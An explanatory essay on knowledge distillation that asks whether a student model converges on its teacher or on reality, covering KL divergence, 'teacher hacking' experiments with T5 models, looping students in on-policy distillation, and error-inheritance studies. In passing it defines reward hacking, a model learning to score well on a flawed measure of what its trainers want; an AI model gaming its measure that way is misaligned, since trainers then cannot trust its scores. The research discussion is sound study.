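# Experiments that separate convergence on the teacher from convergence on reality

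## Why a good teacher hides what its student has learned

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to compress a large, slow network, or a group of networks, into a small one that needs less computation to run. Developers of large language models now use it much more widely, training one model on text generated by another, which is called synthetic data. Because the student learns about the world through the teacher, it may end up resembling either the world the teacher describes or the teacher itself. As long as the teacher describes the world correctly, we can't determine which has happened by checking the student's answers.

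### The teacher's probabilities as a target

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) sets out the standard method of distillation. A classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. A student trained on the whole set of probabilities learns from soft labels, while one trained only on the answer or text the teacher produced learns from hard labels.

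A confident teacher's small probabilities lie so near zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the network's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. At temperature 2, odds of 10,000 to 1 shrink to 100 to 1, and the student can pick up the pattern among the wrong answers. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. (It still trained on the correct labels as well, which gave it a route to the truth that did not run through the teacher.)

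The usual measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It has two directions. Write T(x) for the teacher's probability of an outcome x, and S(x) for the student's:

Forward KL = Σ T(x) · ln( T(x) / S(x) )

Reverse KL = Σ S(x) · ln( S(x) / T(x) )

Suppose the teacher gives yes and no a probability of 0.5 each as answers to a question, while the student gives yes 0.99 and no 0.01. The forward divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01), or −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614. The reverse divergence is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5), or 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637. The forward divergence heavily penalizes the student for nearly ruling out no, because it weights each answer by the teacher's probability. The reverse divergence weights each answer by the student's probability, so it barely penalizes this.

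Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, call forward KL mode-covering, because the student spreads its probability over everything the teacher rates as likely, and reverse KL mode-seeking, because the student settles on one of the teacher's likely outputs. Reverse KL is the common choice in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token (a word or fragment of a word). In one such student, Jin and colleagues found that only 6.8% of tokens came from widely spread probabilities, against 18.5% in its teacher. A student can therefore be much more certain than its teacher without having learned anything that the teacher had not.

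Forward KL has the opposite side effect. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that a student at an optimum of forward KL is on average less certain than its teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains after training. Both divergences depend only on the student's and teacher's probabilities, not on the truth, and reach zero only when those probabilities are equal.

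### Convergence on reality, or on whatever wrote the data

The best-known reason to expect a student to converge on reality at all is a general claim about neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks come to form similar internal representations even when they differ in training objective, data and kind of input (such as pictures or text), and are thereby "converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

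A representation here is the list of numbers into which a network turns an input. What Huh and colleagues compare is the arrangement of the inputs, meaning which ones a network places near which others. Their main score takes each input's nearest neighbours in two networks and counts the share that the networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of visual tasks were also more alike by this score. Huh and colleagues then gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. The resemblance reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement. (Some of the evidence has since shrunk: Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting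 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, find that agreement on near neighbours survives a correction for network size while global similarity mostly does not.)

Huh and colleagues offer three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to form the best one, and networks favour simple fits to their data.

The endpoint they have in mind is a model of the probabilities of the events that produce the data. They make this exact for an idealised case in which events happen in sequence and a sensor turns each one into a different observation, such as a patch of pixels or a word. A certain kind of learner, trained to tell which observations occur close together, ends up with a representation in which the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur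 together and how often they would by chance. Since each observation stands for exactly one event, the similarities are the same for the pictures, the words and the events behind them.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. The table of similarities partly answers this objection, since two networks can share such a table even if neither shares anything with "reality" in the abstract. But Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, regard convergence as well established and still find no consensus on what representations converge to.

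A student trained on synthetic data may instead be converging on its data generator, the teacher. In explaining the pressure from more tasks and data, Huh and colleagues equate reality with the process that generates the data, writing of "the true data generating process (reality)". That is reasonable for photographs, but when a model wrote the training text, the process that generated the data is the model. The idealised proof also assumes that observations lose no information, and a teacher's mistakes can break this assumption. If the teacher writes the same sentence about two different situations, no student can tell from that sentence which one was real. Such a student can learn only which things go together in the teacher's output. Huh and colleagues do predict that larger models will hallucinate less, on the condition that the training data amount to a sufficiently lossless and diverse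 set of measurements, but it is an open question whether a teacher's output meets that condition.

Two other works support the rival reading. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that the hypothesis can be read more modestly, as convergence on whatever structure generates the observations, and argue that similarity between models cannot by itself establish more. On the formal side, Zucchet and Linderman observe that ordinary training on text is already distillation by forward KL, with the distribution that produced the text as the "implicit teacher". For a model trained on human text, that teacher is the distribution of human writing. If synthetic text replaces the human text, the loss keeps its form, but its minimum moves to the probabilities of the model that wrote the synthetic text.

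This establishes what minimises the loss, but a finite student may not reach that minimum. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) showed that students often fail to match their teachers even when they have the same architecture and could in principle match them perfectly. Such a student sometimes beats its teacher on the test set, which an exact copy could not do. The tendency towards simple fits might also bring a student closer to reality if its teacher's mistakes are irregular, because the student may fail to learn them and keep the regular part, which is more often true. The same tendency would preserve mistakes that follow a rule of their own. Much of the dispute depends on which kind of mistake teachers make.

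The difference between converging on a teacher and converging on reality matters for interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity encodes. A feature that tracks the world should appear in any capable model, but one that tracks a teacher may appear only in that teacher's students. Bangachev and colleagues found that the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into a few active components, often match across models better than the raw activations do. How far such matches will extend to models trained on synthetic data depends on what those models converge on.

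### A thousand questions

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the teacher answers 900 correctly. One model copies the teacher perfectly. Another learned the subject without any signal from the teacher and is equally accurate.

| | Perfect copier | Independent learner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Correct on the 900 questions the teacher gets right | 900 | about 810 |
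| Correct on the 100 questions the teacher gets wrong | 0 | about 90 |
| Same wrong answer as the teacher | 100 | about 3 |

The overall score doesn't distinguish the copier from the independent learner, but their answers to the 100 questions the teacher got wrong do. The copier repeats all 100 errors. The independent learner gets a tenth of all questions wrong, so it misses about 10 of these. Each question has three wrong options, so it picks the same one as the teacher about a third of the time, or on roughly 3 questions.

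The arithmetic assumes that a mistake by the teacher doesn't make a mistake by the learner more likely, and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. Real models violate both assumptions, and some wrong answers are more attractive than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

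If the independent learner gives the teacher's wrong answer 60% of the time when both err, its 3 matches become 6. The assumption that it errs on only 10 of the teacher's 100 mistakes is surely too low as well, because questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others. If it erred on 40 and matched the teacher on 60% of those, it would repeat 24 of the teacher's mistakes without having seen anything the teacher wrote. A student that repeats 30 would then be weak evidence of copying, though 30 looks like strong evidence when compared with the idealised figure of 3.

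Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even across developers and architectures, so the baseline rises as models improve. Two models in their sample, from Google and from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The two models have no publicly stated connection, and the agreement rate alone cannot show whether they have an unstated one.

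### What a valid test needs

The example shows that a test must meet three conditions. First, it must include items that the teacher gets wrong. If the teacher is right on every item, the student's distance from the teacher equals its distance from the truth on any measure. Hinton and colleagues' best-known experiment shows how easily this happens. They removed every 3 from the data on which the student learned to match the teacher, so the student could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. The student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against the missing digit, with the correction tuned on that same test set. But the teacher was good at 3s, so a student that had learned the teacher's notion of a 3 would have scored similarly to one that had learned the correct notion.

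The difference can be an error or a choice that facts about the world don't determine. For example, an image generator turns random noise into pictures, and nothing about handwritten digits determines which noise should become which digit. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) reports that students trained only to match the overall distribution of a teacher's pictures still reproduced its individual pairings of noise and picture. Facts about digits could not have led the students to those pairings. The finding concerns image generators and does not show that language models do the same.

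A test also has to measure the student's distance from both the teacher and the truth. On a four-option question, a student that abandons the teacher's wrong answer may choose the right one or one of the two other wrong ones. Closeness to the teacher isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), the forward divergence between a teacher and its student became small during some stretches of training because both spread their probabilities almost evenly over the entire vocabulary, so neither strongly favored any token. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between language-model students' agreement with their teachers and the students' performance.

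Finally, a test needs a model that has had no signal from the teacher, to show how much resemblance arises without copying. Stanton and colleagues illustrate the trap with three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of the inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. Anyone who took agreement for inheritance would call the middle model the better copy of the strongest, when neither is a copy at all. (A control student with a different teacher makes a closer comparison still, because it has also been through distillation.)

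### Where the inputs come from

Even a test that meets all three conditions doesn't establish what kind of data the student learned from. The term "distillation" is often used for two different arrangements. In one, the teacher only labels real inputs, such as photographs, with its probabilities. In the other, the teacher also produces the inputs, such as the passages of text the student trains on.

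Real inputs give the student information about the world that doesn't depend on the teacher's labels. From photographs, for example, it can learn something about which shapes occur, how often, and which appear together, even where the teacher has mislabelled them. Inputs generated by the teacher provide no such independent check. The student never sees anything the teacher leaves out, and it overestimates how common something is when the teacher writes it too often. If a student trained only on generated text corrects one of its teacher's errors, the correction must come from the rest of the teacher's output, the student's earlier training, or its bias towards simple fits.

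The same difference between teacher and reality makes real data a problem for people who want a faithful copy of the teacher. *Flow Map Distillation Without Data* (2025) studies image generators that turn noise into a picture in gradual steps. The usual practice is to train the student on real pictures with noise added, but these are not the intermediate states the teacher passes through when it generates its own pictures. Even a perfectly trained student may therefore fail to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

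Stanton and colleagues saw a related effect when they added pictures from an image generator to a set of real photographs and had the teacher label them all. When the student and teacher had the same design, adding more generated pictures made the student agree more with the teacher but lowered its test accuracy. When the teacher was a committee of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the training set grew along with the share of generated pictures, and the generator was a separate model from the teacher.

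Language models often fall between the two arrangements. A person may write the prompt and the teacher the answer, so only the prompt comes from the world. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it, so the prompt is again the only text from outside the two models. If a student trained on labelled photographs stops making its teacher's mistakes, that is therefore poor evidence that a student trained on generated text will do the same.

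## Measuring distance to the teacher and to the truth at the same time

On ordinary text, it is hard to measure how far a student's probabilities are from the truth, because nobody knows how likely people are to write each possible next word. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a ground truth that they can compute. The experiment then needs a teacher that approximates this truth and a student whose training signal comes only from the teacher.

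### A language model in the role of the truth

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) use one language model, the "oracle", to stand for the truth. The teacher learns from the oracle's responses to prompts, and the student then learns from the teacher's soft labels. The prompts come from three real datasets: XSum (news articles to summarise), WMT-14 (English sentences to translate into German) and Natural Instructions (a wide range of tasks described in words). The teachers and students are Google's T5 models, and in the main experiments the teacher is T5-large and the student is the smaller T5-base.

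Since the teacher, student and oracle are all language models, the researchers can read the probability that each assigns to any token. They track two distances during training. The proxy metric is the forward KL divergence between teacher and student, which distillation tries to reduce. To measure it, the researchers have the teacher write a response to each prompt and add up the divergence at every token. The golden metric is the forward KL divergence between oracle and student, which plays no part in training. The researchers measure it the same way, but on responses written by the oracle.

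Tiapkin and colleagues use the term "teacher hacking" for cases where the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while getting farther from the truth. The name comes from reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a flawed measure of what its trainers want. Teacher hacking would be unsurprising if the student started out closer to the truth than its teacher, because imitating the teacher would then move it away from the truth. It is more surprising when the teacher is the larger model, as it is here.

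In the first experiment, the teacher wrote one response to each prompt, and the student trained on this fixed set for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, so a plot of one against the other is U-shaped. The harm looks modest judging by the axes of the XSum plot, where the distance from the teacher falls from about 13 to 9 while the distance from the oracle stays between about 18.8 and 19.8. Stopping after one to three epochs avoided the rise, because the distance from the oracle was still stable at that point.

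The same thing happened on the translation and instruction tasks, and when the researchers replaced forward KL with reverse KL or a symmetric mixture of the two. The one exception was the pairing of T5-large as teacher with the much smaller T5-small as student, where the distance from the teacher also rose slightly. Tiapkin and colleagues attributed this to ordinary overfitting.

When they replaced the fixed responses with fresh ones, written for each batch by either the teacher or the current student, both distances fell throughout training. When the student wrote fresh responses for only 10% of the batches, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the hacking disappeared.

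In the second experiment, the students trained on fresh data ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle than the student trained on fixed data. This suggests that the student in the first experiment moved away from the truth because it trained repeatedly on one limited sample of the teacher's output, not because it got too close to the teacher. Tiapkin and colleagues describe the student as exploiting the teacher's imperfections, but their curves don't show any particular imperfection that the student picked up.

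A third experiment varied the diversity of the fixed data while keeping the total number of responses the same. One student trained on half the prompts with two responses to each, and another on a fifth of the prompts with five responses to each. On XSum, the less diverse data left the distance from the teacher almost unchanged but increased the distance from the oracle. This is the paper's most useful result for telling the two kinds of convergence apart, because students about equally close to the teacher differed in how close they were to the truth. The effect also appeared on the instruction task but hardly at all in translation, perhaps because the sentences in that collection are short and fairly uniform. Enlarging the data set by adding a second or third response to every prompt reduced both distances on XSum.

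A little algebra shows how the two metrics can move in opposite directions. Write O(x) for the oracle's probability of a response x, and T(x) and S(x) for the teacher's and the student's:

Golden metric = Σ O(x) · ln( O(x) / T(x) ) + Σ O(x) · ln( T(x) / S(x) )

Proxy metric = Σ T(x) · ln( T(x) / S(x) )

The first sum in the golden metric is the teacher's distance from the oracle, which stays constant while the student trains. The second sum is the proxy metric with the oracle's weights in place of the teacher's. If the proxy metric falls while the golden metric rises, the student must have shifted, on average, toward responses that the teacher overrates relative to those that it underrates. This average is over changes in the logarithms of the student's probabilities, with each response weighted by the gap between the teacher's probability and the oracle's. Because the shift is relative,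 the student may have become more likely to write both kinds of response and less likely to write ones that the teacher rates correctly. The shift occurs whenever the proxy metric falls and the golden metric rises, so it doesn't explain what caused the harm.

### When the student chooses where the comparison takes place

The finding that fresh data prevents hacking has an exception. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation to train students on mathematics problems. Some responses fell into repetitive loops, and one student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with such loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it.

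The teacher scores each token based on everything the student has written so far. After a sentence has appeared sixteen times, the teacher also assigns a high probability to another repetition, so the two models' predictions match almost perfectly on a worthless response. Sixteen repetitions lowered the divergence between them by a factor of 63. When Yu and colleagues had the teacher continue from the beginning of a student's loop, it kept looping in 93% of cases.

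The two results are compatible, because the researchers measured closeness on different text. Tiapkin and colleagues' main proxy metric uses responses the teacher wrote, so a student cannot lower it by writing loops. Yu and colleagues measured the divergence on the student's own text, so the student's behaviour affected the contexts in which it was compared with the teacher. The models and tasks also differed. A report that a student is close to its teacher therefore means little unless readers know whose text the researchers used.

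Yu and colleagues also tested which parts of the text were most useful for training. Training only on the 60% of positions where teacher and student agreed most raised a student's average score from 6.87% to 7.18%, while training on the 20% where they disagreed most raised it to 14.58%.

### A factor that the teacher cannot represent

Tiapkin and colleagues used an imperfect copy of the oracle as the teacher but did not control what it got wrong. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) study a teacher that entirely lacks one known part of the truth.

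Their three parties are small networks of the same type. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, which are random numbers, and passes it through an S-shaped function. The network then adds up the results and rescales them. In the network that represents the truth, every hidden unit responds to a shared factor called U₃, which corresponds to one combination of the inputs. The researchers set its strength with a single number, δ. The teacher has the same design as the truth but lacks U₃.

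Write t₀ for the true output on some input, t for the teacher's output and s for the student's. With E[ ] meaning the average over all inputs, Hara and Hino define four quantities:

| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| E_ts | ½ E[(t − s)²] | How badly the student imitates the teacher |
| E_t0s | ½ E[(t₀ − s)²] | The student's true error |
| E_t0t | ½ E[(t₀ − t)²] | The teacher's own error |
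| Δ | E_t0s − E_ts | The gap between true error and imitation error |

At each training step, the student receives an input and adjusts its weights according to the difference between the teacher's output and its own, t − s. Neither output depends on δ. If the researchers make U₃ stronger, a student trained on the same examples still finishes with the same weights, so E_ts doesn't change. The true output does change, but the student isn't trained on it. Hara and Hino prove that the true error always rises with δ. It also rises faster when the truth has more hidden units, roughly in proportion to their number, because U₃ pushes all the units in the same direction and the effects add up.

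They calculated this for truths with 2 to 12 hidden units and students with 1 to 8. With δ = 0.15 and 12 hidden units in the truth, the gap Δ was about 0.27. The imitation error was about 0.34 for a student with one unit and about 0.09 for large students. The gap was almost the same for students of all sizes, so a large student's true error was about 0.36, four times its imitation error.

Comparing the two errors helps distinguish a deficient teacher from a student that is too small. If the imitation error is low and the true error is high, the student has copied its teacher successfully and the teacher is the problem. A better teacher would help, but a larger student would not help much. If the imitation error is high and the gap is small, the student is the bottleneck. Hara and Hino also sort their results into regions using cutoffs of 0.15 for the imitation error and 0.18 for the true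 error, but these regions can be misleading. With δ at 0.15, the single-unit student of a 12-unit truth exceeds both cutoffs and is correctly classified as too small, but the label doesn't show that its teacher is also deficient. Hara and Hino base their conclusions on the errors and the gap because the regions depend on the choice of cutoffs.

E_ts is invariant by design, since the researchers kept U₃ out of everything the student receives from the teacher. The proof is still useful because it shows that even a complete record of the imitation error may contain no information about what the teacher leaves out. This limits a practical suggestion by Tiapkin and colleagues. They noticed that with fresh data the distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, and that with fixed data it departed from this line when hacking occurred. They propose watching for such a departure,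 which requires no oracle. This may well detect a student that has trained too long on the same responses, but it cannot detect an omission like U₃, which does not change the curve.

In Hara and Hino's model, each hidden unit of the teacher has a quirk of its own, unrelated to the quirks of the true network's units. To simplify their equations, they assume that the student never picks up these quirks. With δ at zero, the student then ends up exactly as far from the truth as from the teacher, even though the teacher and the truth still differ. They note that without this assumption, the student could learn some of the quirks and end up somewhat closer to the teacher. The model is therefore informative about what a teacher omits, but it excludes one way a student could inherit its teacher's peculiarities.

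### The direction of the student's departures

The three errors are linked by an identity. The student's difference from the truth is the teacher's difference from the truth plus the student's difference from the teacher:

t₀ − s = (t₀ − t) + (t − s)

Squaring both sides gives

(t₀ − s)² = (t₀ − t)² + (t − s)² + 2(t₀ − t)(t − s)

and averaging over inputs and halving gives

E_t0s = E_t0t + E_ts + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

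The last term is negative, and the true error shrinks, when the student's answer departs from the teacher's in the direction of the truth; the term is positive when the student's answer departs in the opposite direction.

Suppose the teacher's own error is 0.10 and the imitation error is 0.02. Each error is defined as half an average square, so the average squares are 0.20 and 0.04. The average of a product can't exceed, in absolute value, the square root of the product of the two average squares, which here is √(0.20 × 0.04), or about 0.089. The last term therefore lies between about −0.089 and +0.089.

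| How the student departs from the teacher | Last term | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly toward the truth | −0.089 | 0.031 |
| With no correlation to the teacher's error | 0 | 0.120 |
| Wholly away from the truth | +0.089 | 0.209 |

All three students are equally close to the teacher, but the first has less than a third of the teacher's error and the last has more than double it. Distance to the teacher alone therefore cannot show whether a student is converging on its teacher or on reality.

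If the student's departures from its teacher are uncorrelated with the direction of the truth, the student does worse than the teacher, with an error of 0.12 rather than 0.10. To do better in this example, its departures must have a correlation of more than about 0.22 with that direction. This requirement is modest, but something has to produce the correlation.

The range narrows as imitation improves. With an imitation error of 0.0002, a hundredth of the earlier figure, the true error must lie between about 0.091 and 0.109. In the limit of perfect imitation it equals the teacher's error, and Δ equals E_t0t. But calculating how much room is left for a student to differ requires the teacher's own error, and hence some access to the truth. (The identity holds for squared errors. These particular numbers don't carry over to KL divergences.)

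### Errors that average out and errors that remain

Inconsistency in a teacher's mistakes can push its student toward the truth. Miyoshi and Okada's *Analysis of on-line learning* (2006) analyses three networks that each output a weighted sum of their inputs plus random noise. One network is the truth. The teacher learns from the truth's noisy outputs in steps so large that its weights never settle and keep moving around the correct ones. The student learns only from the teacher.

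Whether the student overtakes its teacher depends on its learning rate, which sets how far each example moves its weights. The teacher's rate was 1.0. At a rate of 1.2, the student was always worse than the teacher. At 0.3, it started worse, overtook the teacher fairly early and stayed ahead. The student ended up better than the teacher at rates below 0.58. As the rate approaches zero, the student's weights end up matching the truth exactly, even though it never sees the true network's outputs.

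A slow learner averages over many examples. The teacher's weights are off in different directions at different times, so most of the errors cancel, and the truth is what the examples have in common. However, learning this way takes longer.

Miyoshi and Okada also found that a teacher's error can average out even if it never changes, provided that the student has several teachers. In *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, they trained a student on a group of fixed, imperfect teachers in turn. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two networks' weights, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction. With three teachers that each had a similarity of 0.7 to the truth and whose errors were independent of each other, a student with a learning rate of 0.3 became more accurate than any of them. For learning rates below 1, using more teachers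 or more varied teachers reduced the student's error. For rates above 1, both increased it, because the student overcorrected toward each teacher in turn.

Their formulas also cover teachers that share some errors. With very many teachers and a very low learning rate, the student's similarity to the truth approaches the teachers' similarity to the truth divided by the square root of their similarity to each other. If each teacher's similarity to the truth is 0.7 and their errors are independent, their similarity to each other is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the student approaches 0.7/√0.49 = 1. If their similarity to each other is 0.6 instead, the student reaches at most about 0.90, and if they are identical, it stays at 0.7. Averaging removes only the errors that the teachers don't share, and the figures on correlated errors suggest that language models share many.

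Hara and Hino's missing factor is an error that never averages out. Every example from their teacher lacks U₃ in the same way, so no learning rate or student size can restore it. The student receives the full input, from which it could compute U₃, and correct labels could teach it to do so. But nothing in the teacher's outputs depends on U₃, so training on them doesn't teach the student to compute it. Real inputs alone therefore don't protect the student when all the labels come from a teacher with a structural fault.

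Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada describe an intermediate case in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*. Their true network follows a rule that neither the teacher nor the student can represent, and the teacher keeps moving around that network. The student is more accurate than the teacher for a while, but ends up with the same error as the teacher. Being more accurate than the teacher early on therefore does not prove that a student is converging on the truth.

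For language models, the difference between random and structural error is partly one of frequency. Suppose that a teacher answers a question correctly in 70% of its responses and gives one particular wrong answer in the other 30%. A student that copies these probabilities exactly and always gives its most likely answer will always be right. If the percentages are the other way round, the same student will always be wrong, however many responses it sees. (Planting errors at a known rate makes it possible to test this directly.)

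Some errors of language-model teachers appear to be systematic in this way. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared the likelihoods that teachers assigned to reasoning ending in right and wrong answers to the same prompt. On some tasks, the reasoning that ended in a wrong answer got the higher likelihood more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced this rate by only a few percentage points, and occasionally a larger teacher was worse. Training a student on more samples of these likelihoods will not cancel out the preference for wrong answers.

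These small networks were all untrained before learning from their teachers, but a language-model student has usually been pretrained, so it may already have learned what its teacher omits. Experiments in which weak models teach stronger ones test which kinds of error such students correct.

### Whether the oracle is too easy to learn

One objection to Tiapkin and colleagues' results is that the oracle they treat as "truth" is itself a language model. Another network can approximate its response probabilities fairly well, whereas some facts about the world are much harder to learn from text. The oracle also makes mistakes, so a student that gets closer to it isn't necessarily getting closer to the facts.

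This objection leaves the harmful result mostly intact. Students moved away from the oracle even though it was a comparatively easy truth to learn, and there is no obvious reason why a harder truth would prevent this. But the objection weakens the reassuring result about fresh data. If the teacher was mainly a blurrier version of the oracle, then approaching the teacher also meant approaching the oracle, at least up to a point. But a teacher that lacks part of the truth entirely will leave that part out of every fresh response. Hara and Hino's design has the opposite bias, because they chose the missing factor so that the student would never get information about it. Real teachers probably have both kinds of fault, and neither experiment can show in what proportion.

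It is also possible to do without the oracle for some purposes. The forward KL divergence from the truth to the student has two parts:

Σ O(x) · ln( O(x) / S(x) ) = Σ O(x) · ln O(x) − Σ O(x) · ln S(x)

The first part depends only on the truth, so it stays the same throughout training, though its value for human writing is unknown. The second part, with its minus sign, is the student's ordinary loss on text drawn from the truth, which researchers can estimate from human text that the student hasn't seen. The student's divergence from human writing therefore rises and falls by the same amount as this loss. Researchers could look for a U-shaped curve with people in the role of the oracle, though they wouldn't know how high above zero the curve lies.

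*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) comes close to such a test, using real text as the truth. It compares a distilled student with a baseline model and sorts tokens by whether the baseline, the teacher, both or neither ranked the correct token among their ten most likely predictions. Distillation made no difference on the roughly 68% of tokens where both did. The student's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 30–40% better than the baseline's on the 2–5% where only the teacher did, and 55–65% worse on the 2–4% where only the baseline did.

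The student appears to follow its teacher both toward the truth and away from it, and the paper presents the analysis as causal, but the way the tokens were chosen would produce some of this pattern by itself. Among the tokens that the baseline got right and the teacher got wrong, the baseline was lucky on some. Any other model, even one that had no contact with the teacher, would tend to do worse than the baseline on those tokens. For the same reason, any other model would tend to do better than the baseline on the tokens that the baseline got wrong. Scoring a control student with a different teacher on the same tokens would show how much of the loss is due to the teacher's influence.

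## Do students repeat their teacher's own mistakes?

Every real teacher already makes mistakes, so researchers can look for them in its students without planting anything. The basic measure is error-conditioned agreement: of the inputs the teacher gets wrong, the share on which another model gives the same answer as the teacher. Because models that have had no contact with the teacher repeat some of its mistakes too, the useful quantity is the excess over a control student, which trains in the same way but without that teacher's signal:

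Excess inheritance = (student's agreement on the teacher's mistakes) − (control student's agreement on the same mistakes)

If a student repeats 70% of its teacher's mistakes and a control repeats 65%, only 5 percentage points are evidence of copying.

### Students with and without a teacher

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, made this comparison on images, audio and text, and trained 4,189 models in all. In their main experiments, student and teacher have the same architecture and start from the same initial weights, so a lack of capacity can't prevent the student from matching its teacher. The student learns from the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities together:

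Loss = (1 − α) · (loss on the correct labels) + α · KL(teacher, student)

The researchers set α, the weight on the teacher, to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

The experiments used two kinds of control. The reordered control starts from the same weights as the teacher but is trained on the data in a different order, using only the correct labels. It shows how much two networks resemble each other because they share an architecture, initial weights and a dataset. The uniform-target control keeps the student's loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with 1/K for each of the K classes. This target contains no information about the teacher, so it shows the effect of softening the labels alone.

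For most combinations of dataset and architecture, the researchers trained three teachers, and then ten students of each teacher for every setting. They counted knowledge as transferred only if the students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were, on most of their measures of similarity. They then separated the inputs that the teacher got right from those it got wrong:

Δ_correct = A_correct(student) − A_correct(control)

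Δ_incorrect = A_incorrect(student) − A_incorrect(control)

A_correct is a model's rate of agreement with the teacher on inputs the teacher gets right, and A_incorrect is the rate on inputs the teacher gets wrong. Δ_incorrect, the excess inheritance, is the student's A_incorrect minus that of the control that did best.

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a network that had learned nothing from one teacher agreed with it as often as the teacher's own students did. The students, with α at 0.9, disagreed with the teacher on 4.2% of test images, and so did the uniform-target control, with α at 0.1. The reordered control disagreed on 4.5%, which on its own might suggest that the students copied the teacher a little. The uniform-target control was also slightly more accurate than the students, at 95.7% against 95.4%.

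The effect was much larger on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, but only for some teachers. The original teachers had fitted the training labels almost perfectly, so their probabilities on the training images nearly duplicated the correct labels, and their students had little else to copy. Excess inheritance was only about 0.2 points. When the researchers randomly distorted the training images, the teacher's accuracy on training data fell from almost 100% to 84%, its test accuracy rose from 60.5% to 63.9%, and excess inheritance rose to about 12 points. Students inherited more mistakes from the more accurate teacher because its probabilities differed more from the training labels.

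The researchers found the strongest transfer in a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's works. The teacher predicted the right character 57.3% of the time. With α at 0.9, its students disagreed with it on 18.2% of characters, compared with 24.6% for the reordered control. Agreement rose by about 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. The distilled students were still slightly more accurate than either control, despite copying the teacher's mistakes.

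Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that when distillation transfers anything substantial, it favours the teacher's errors. Their explanation starts from the loss. On a single training example, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal

(1 − α) · (correct label) + α · (teacher's probabilities)

Suppose α is 0.9 and the teacher assigns probability 0.3 to the right answer and 0.7 to a wrong one. The student then does best by assigning 0.37 to the right answer and 0.63 to the wrong one. Students and controls both receive the correct labels, so the teacher mainly adds its departures from those labels. It is therefore unsurprising that students inherit errors, and a further experiment, in which a teacher learned to write "tha" for "the", confirmed that they can pick up a specific mistake. But this setup also limits the result to students that have the correct labels. A student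 trained only on its teacher's output would learn the teacher's correct answers from it too.

### How much room there was to agree

A ceiling effect could explain why distillation appears to favour the teacher's errors. If a control already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the teacher's correct answers, distillation can raise that agreement by at most 5 points. Agreement on the teacher's mistakes usually starts much lower, so it can rise more even if students don't copy mistakes more readily.

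The ceiling is very low on SVHN, where a student can gain at most about 2.4 points on images that the teacher gets right and the reordered control gets wrong. The teacher and the control disagree on only 4.5% of images. Because they are about equally accurate, each is right where the other is wrong on about the same number of images, so the teacher can be right in at most about half of the disagreements.

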